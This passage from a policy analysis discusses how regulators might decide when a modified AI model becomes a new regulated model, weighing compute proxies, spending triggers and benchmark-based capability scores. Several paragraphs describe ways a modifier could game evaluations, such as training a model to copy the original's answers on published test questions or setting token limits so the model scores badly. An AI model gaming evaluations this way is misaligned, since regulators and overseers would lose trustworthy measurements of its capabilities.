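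A proxy is useful only if it predicts behavior. The protocol for checking this covers compute and other proxies, and examines one method of modification at a time. Researchers would vary every proxy that describes the method and measure how much each model's capability profile changes. For quantization, they might store three models at 8, 6 and 4 bits per parameter and test each version with ADeLe. If one proxy or a combination predicts the change well enough, regulators could convert a threshold for behavior into a threshold for the proxy.

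The study sets no threshold for the L1 distance, CAPA or any proxy. It treats the choice of threshold as a policy decision, and it lacked data on how many modified models each possible threshold would cover. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published results from the full protocol.

Several 2026 papers come close, all using LoRA (a common technique that trains a small set of added parameters) or a variant. Their results don't support a simple proxy. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) varied the size and position of the added parameters in four small models and found that the effects on safety and capability differed widely with the set-up. In *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026), one model kept about 80% of its score on general multiple-choice questions after learning to use tools,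 while another kept 61%. *Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation* (2026) found that the decisive setting seemed to be the effective step size (how far each update moves the model), which a company can double without using more compute or data.

Another possible trigger is a forecast, based on the training data, of how the model will change. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) tested such a method on a 32-billion-parameter model. The method correctly predicted that one unintended behavior would become more common, but it predicted a rate of 23%, and the actual rate after training was 63%. That is accurate enough for a warning but not for a legal threshold. On a smaller model, the forecast took less than a fifth of the chip time that training did.

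### Whether a small company could run the comparison

For a company that modifies an open model, comparing behavior is cheap. Take the travel agency that fine-tunes a model on customers' emails with 10^20 FLOP. If the model has 8 billion parameters and writes 1,000 tokens per question, running all 16,000 ADeLe questions on both versions takes

2 × 16,000 × 1,000 × 2 × (8 × 10^9) ≈ 5 × 10^17 FLOP.

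That is half a percent of the compute used for the fine-tuning, and would cost less than a dollar at Heim and Koessler's optimistic prices. It might cost a few dollars in practice, because chips work less efficiently when a model is answering questions. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) reports that a full audit of small fine-tuned models takes minutes to hours of compute, and concludes that access matters more than compute. For instance, a customer that fine-tunes through an API may not be able to see the probabilities that the full version of CAPA needs.

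The tests mainly take staff time, because somebody has to run them correctly and defend the result. The travel agency could run them before release but not before training, so it might pay for a modification and only then learn that it had become a provider.

A modifier could also cheat to stay below a distance threshold by making the new model resemble the old one just on the test, for example by training it to reproduce the original's answers to the published questions. Burden and colleagues recommend watching for leaked questions, rewording them and restricting access to the tests. Those precautions help, but a small company couldn't check its own model if the questions were secret. A regulator could publish one set for self-assessment and keep another secret for spot checks.

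### Triggers based on the company

Lawmakers could avoid defining what counts as a new model by regulating companies instead. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper by Ball and Ramakrishnan, proposes covering any developer whose spending on advanced AI research and development exceeded a set amount, for example $1 billion, in the previous calendar year, or is planned to exceed it in the current one.

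Some argue for triggers based on a company's spending because legislators can follow spending more easily than technical changes in models. A rule about companies can also cover dangers that don't come from any one model, such as poor protection of algorithmic secrets or an employee who sabotages safety systems. Banking regulators take a similar approach, because a safe financial product can become risky overnight if the bank behind it is badly run.

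Under their proposal, a law would also not need to distinguish new models from modified ones. A covered developer would report at regular intervals on new capabilities and dangerous tendencies in all its models. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to substantially increase capability or risk, whether it called the result a new model or an update.

This works well for a laboratory that constantly modifies its own models, but does little about modifiers outside the largest companies. The security firm that spent $28 million on chips to make a leading open model better at hacking would be far below the threshold, even if it spent ten times that on salaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that their approach would cover too little if dangerous capabilities spread to models behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer for that.

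A spending test is easy to apply. The travel agency can tell, without hiring anyone and before it trains anything, that it doesn't spend $1 billion on AI research. Unlike SB 53's revenue threshold, a spending test also doesn't depend on the size of a company's other business. A company near the threshold would find the test harder to apply, because it would have to decide which salaries, chips and failed projects count.

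A company might also divide the spending among its subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to look through such arrangements, such as by using banking law's tests of common control. They expect evasion to be obvious because so few companies are at the frontier. That seems right for subsidiaries but is less clear for a group of independent companies that each pay for part of a model's development, or for a company that records research as ordinary product engineering.

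The number of people who use a model is another possible trigger, and the Joint Research Centre's *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* proposes a way to measure it. The number of users matters for harms such as bias, which grow with use even if the model isn't especially capable. But before release, a modifier can only guess how many people will use its model, and someone who publishes an open model may never know.

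### Direct tests of capability

A law could instead ask whether the finished model is among the most capable. The Joint Research Centre's *A Proposal to Identify High Impact Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) shows how this might work for the EU's systemic-risk class. Its authors ran 33 models on four benchmarks covering general knowledge, graduate-level science, mathematics and programming. They used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination of scores that best separates the models, to turn the results into one number:

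Score = 2.60 × knowledge + 3.27 × science + 2.30 × mathematics + 1.98 × programming − 5.25

Each result is a fraction between 0 and 1. The regulator chooses a reference model, and any model that scores at least as high counts as having high-impact capabilities. The study's example is GPT-4o, which scores 0.99. That model was already dated when the study appeared, and the study suggests o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 as more realistic references for July 2025.

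Small differences can decide the outcome. Mistral Large, a French model, scored 0.94. A modifier that raised its science result by 1.6 percentage points, about three more correct answers on a 198-question test, would push it over the threshold. Hobbhahn and colleagues would average three runs of most tests, which reduces the effect of luck but doesn't remove it.

They propose testing in stages to save money. A model that scores below an illustrative 65% on general knowledge needs no further tests. Other models are then tested on science and mathematics, and only those that pass go on to programming and to longer tasks that a model carries out on its own. This would spare the travel agency most of the work if its model is weak. But it could also miss a specialised model, because one trained intensively on hacking might fail the knowledge test and never reach the harder ones.

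The study treats a benchmark as too burdensome if it costs roughly more than $1,000 to run or takes a skilled person more than roughly three days. A company running all six proposed benchmarks might therefore spend up to $6,000 and 18 working days, which is trivial for the security firm but a lot for someone whose fine-tuning cost $70. Because the tests go out of date, the study also recommends revising the benchmarks and thresholds every six months, so a modifier could start work under one standard and release its model under another.

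A company can easily make a model do badly on a test. In the study's trial, DeepSeek-R1 scored far below an 8-billion-parameter Llama model because it kept running out of tokens before submitting an answer. That was an accident, as the study points out, but a company could set the same token limit on purpose. The study proposes that the regulator specify the procedure in detail and, if the regulator gets a better score with the same methods, use that score instead of the company's. According to the study, companies are also likely to avoid low scores to protect their reputations. That should restrain a laboratory competing for customers, but not a small firm that never publishes its results.

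Ball and Ramakrishnan's more basic objection is that a company has a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities if finding one triggers its duties. They think this would be especially harmful now, because the public depends on developers to discover what their models can do. A trigger with no published criteria is even worse, because a company has nothing to test its model against. The advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models based on unspecified criteria.

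A capability score also doesn't show who is responsible for the capability. If the travel agency fine-tuned one of the best open models, the result would score above the threshold even though the agency had only made the model more polite. For modifiers, the regulator needs to know both how capable the finished model is and how much the modification changed it.

### Using compute to decide who must test

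These weaknesses matter less if the law separates the duty to test from the duties that follow. A company that used enough compute to modify a model would have to test it, and whether the company became the model's provider would depend on the results. Companies could then no longer avoid regulation by not testing.

The compute figure should be the finished model's total, since most of the small modifications that matter use too little compute to count on their own. Suppose every company that releases a modified model with a total above 10^25 FLOP must compare it with the original:

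- The travel agency's usual model, at 7 × 10^23 FLOP, needs no test. If the agency switches to a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, it has to run the comparison, but it has no further duties if little has changed.
- The coding company whose additional training brought its model to 2 × 10^25 FLOP has to test it and would probably become a provider.
- The security firm has to test its model, although its training added only 20% to the original compute. Whether it becomes a provider depends on whether the tests cover hacking.

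Most modifiers wouldn't need to know the original model's exact compute, only whether it was above the threshold. In many cases, they could check this on the list of systemic-risk models that the AI Act requires the Commission to publish. The original developer could also publish its test results in a standard form, so that a modifier would have to test only the new version.

The tests would have to cover specific dangers as well as broad abilities. The Joint Research Centre's *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks in General-Purpose AI Model* proposes combining a capability threshold with safety benchmarks for areas such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation and loss of control. Only models above the threshold, or intended for high-risk fields, would need the most expensive tests. Many of these benchmarks are still in development, so a regulator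 could begin with those for cyberattacks and add others as they improve.

The 10^25 FLOP line would still miss some striking modifications. The s1 researchers started from a model trained with about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so nobody would have had to test their version. Lowering the line to 10^24 would include it, but would also require tests from many more companies that had changed their models very little. The lower line is easier to justify if the first test takes an afternoon and costs a few dollars than if it takes weeks.

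The EU could introduce part of this without a new law. Under Article 51, the European Commission can supplement the benchmarks and indicators for systemic risk by delegated act, and it can also revise its guidelines on modifiers. But guidelines can't make testing compulsory, so requiring it of modifiers who aren't yet providers would probably need legislation. That legislation could include a presumption that a company which skips the test has changed the model significantly, which the company could rebut by running the test.
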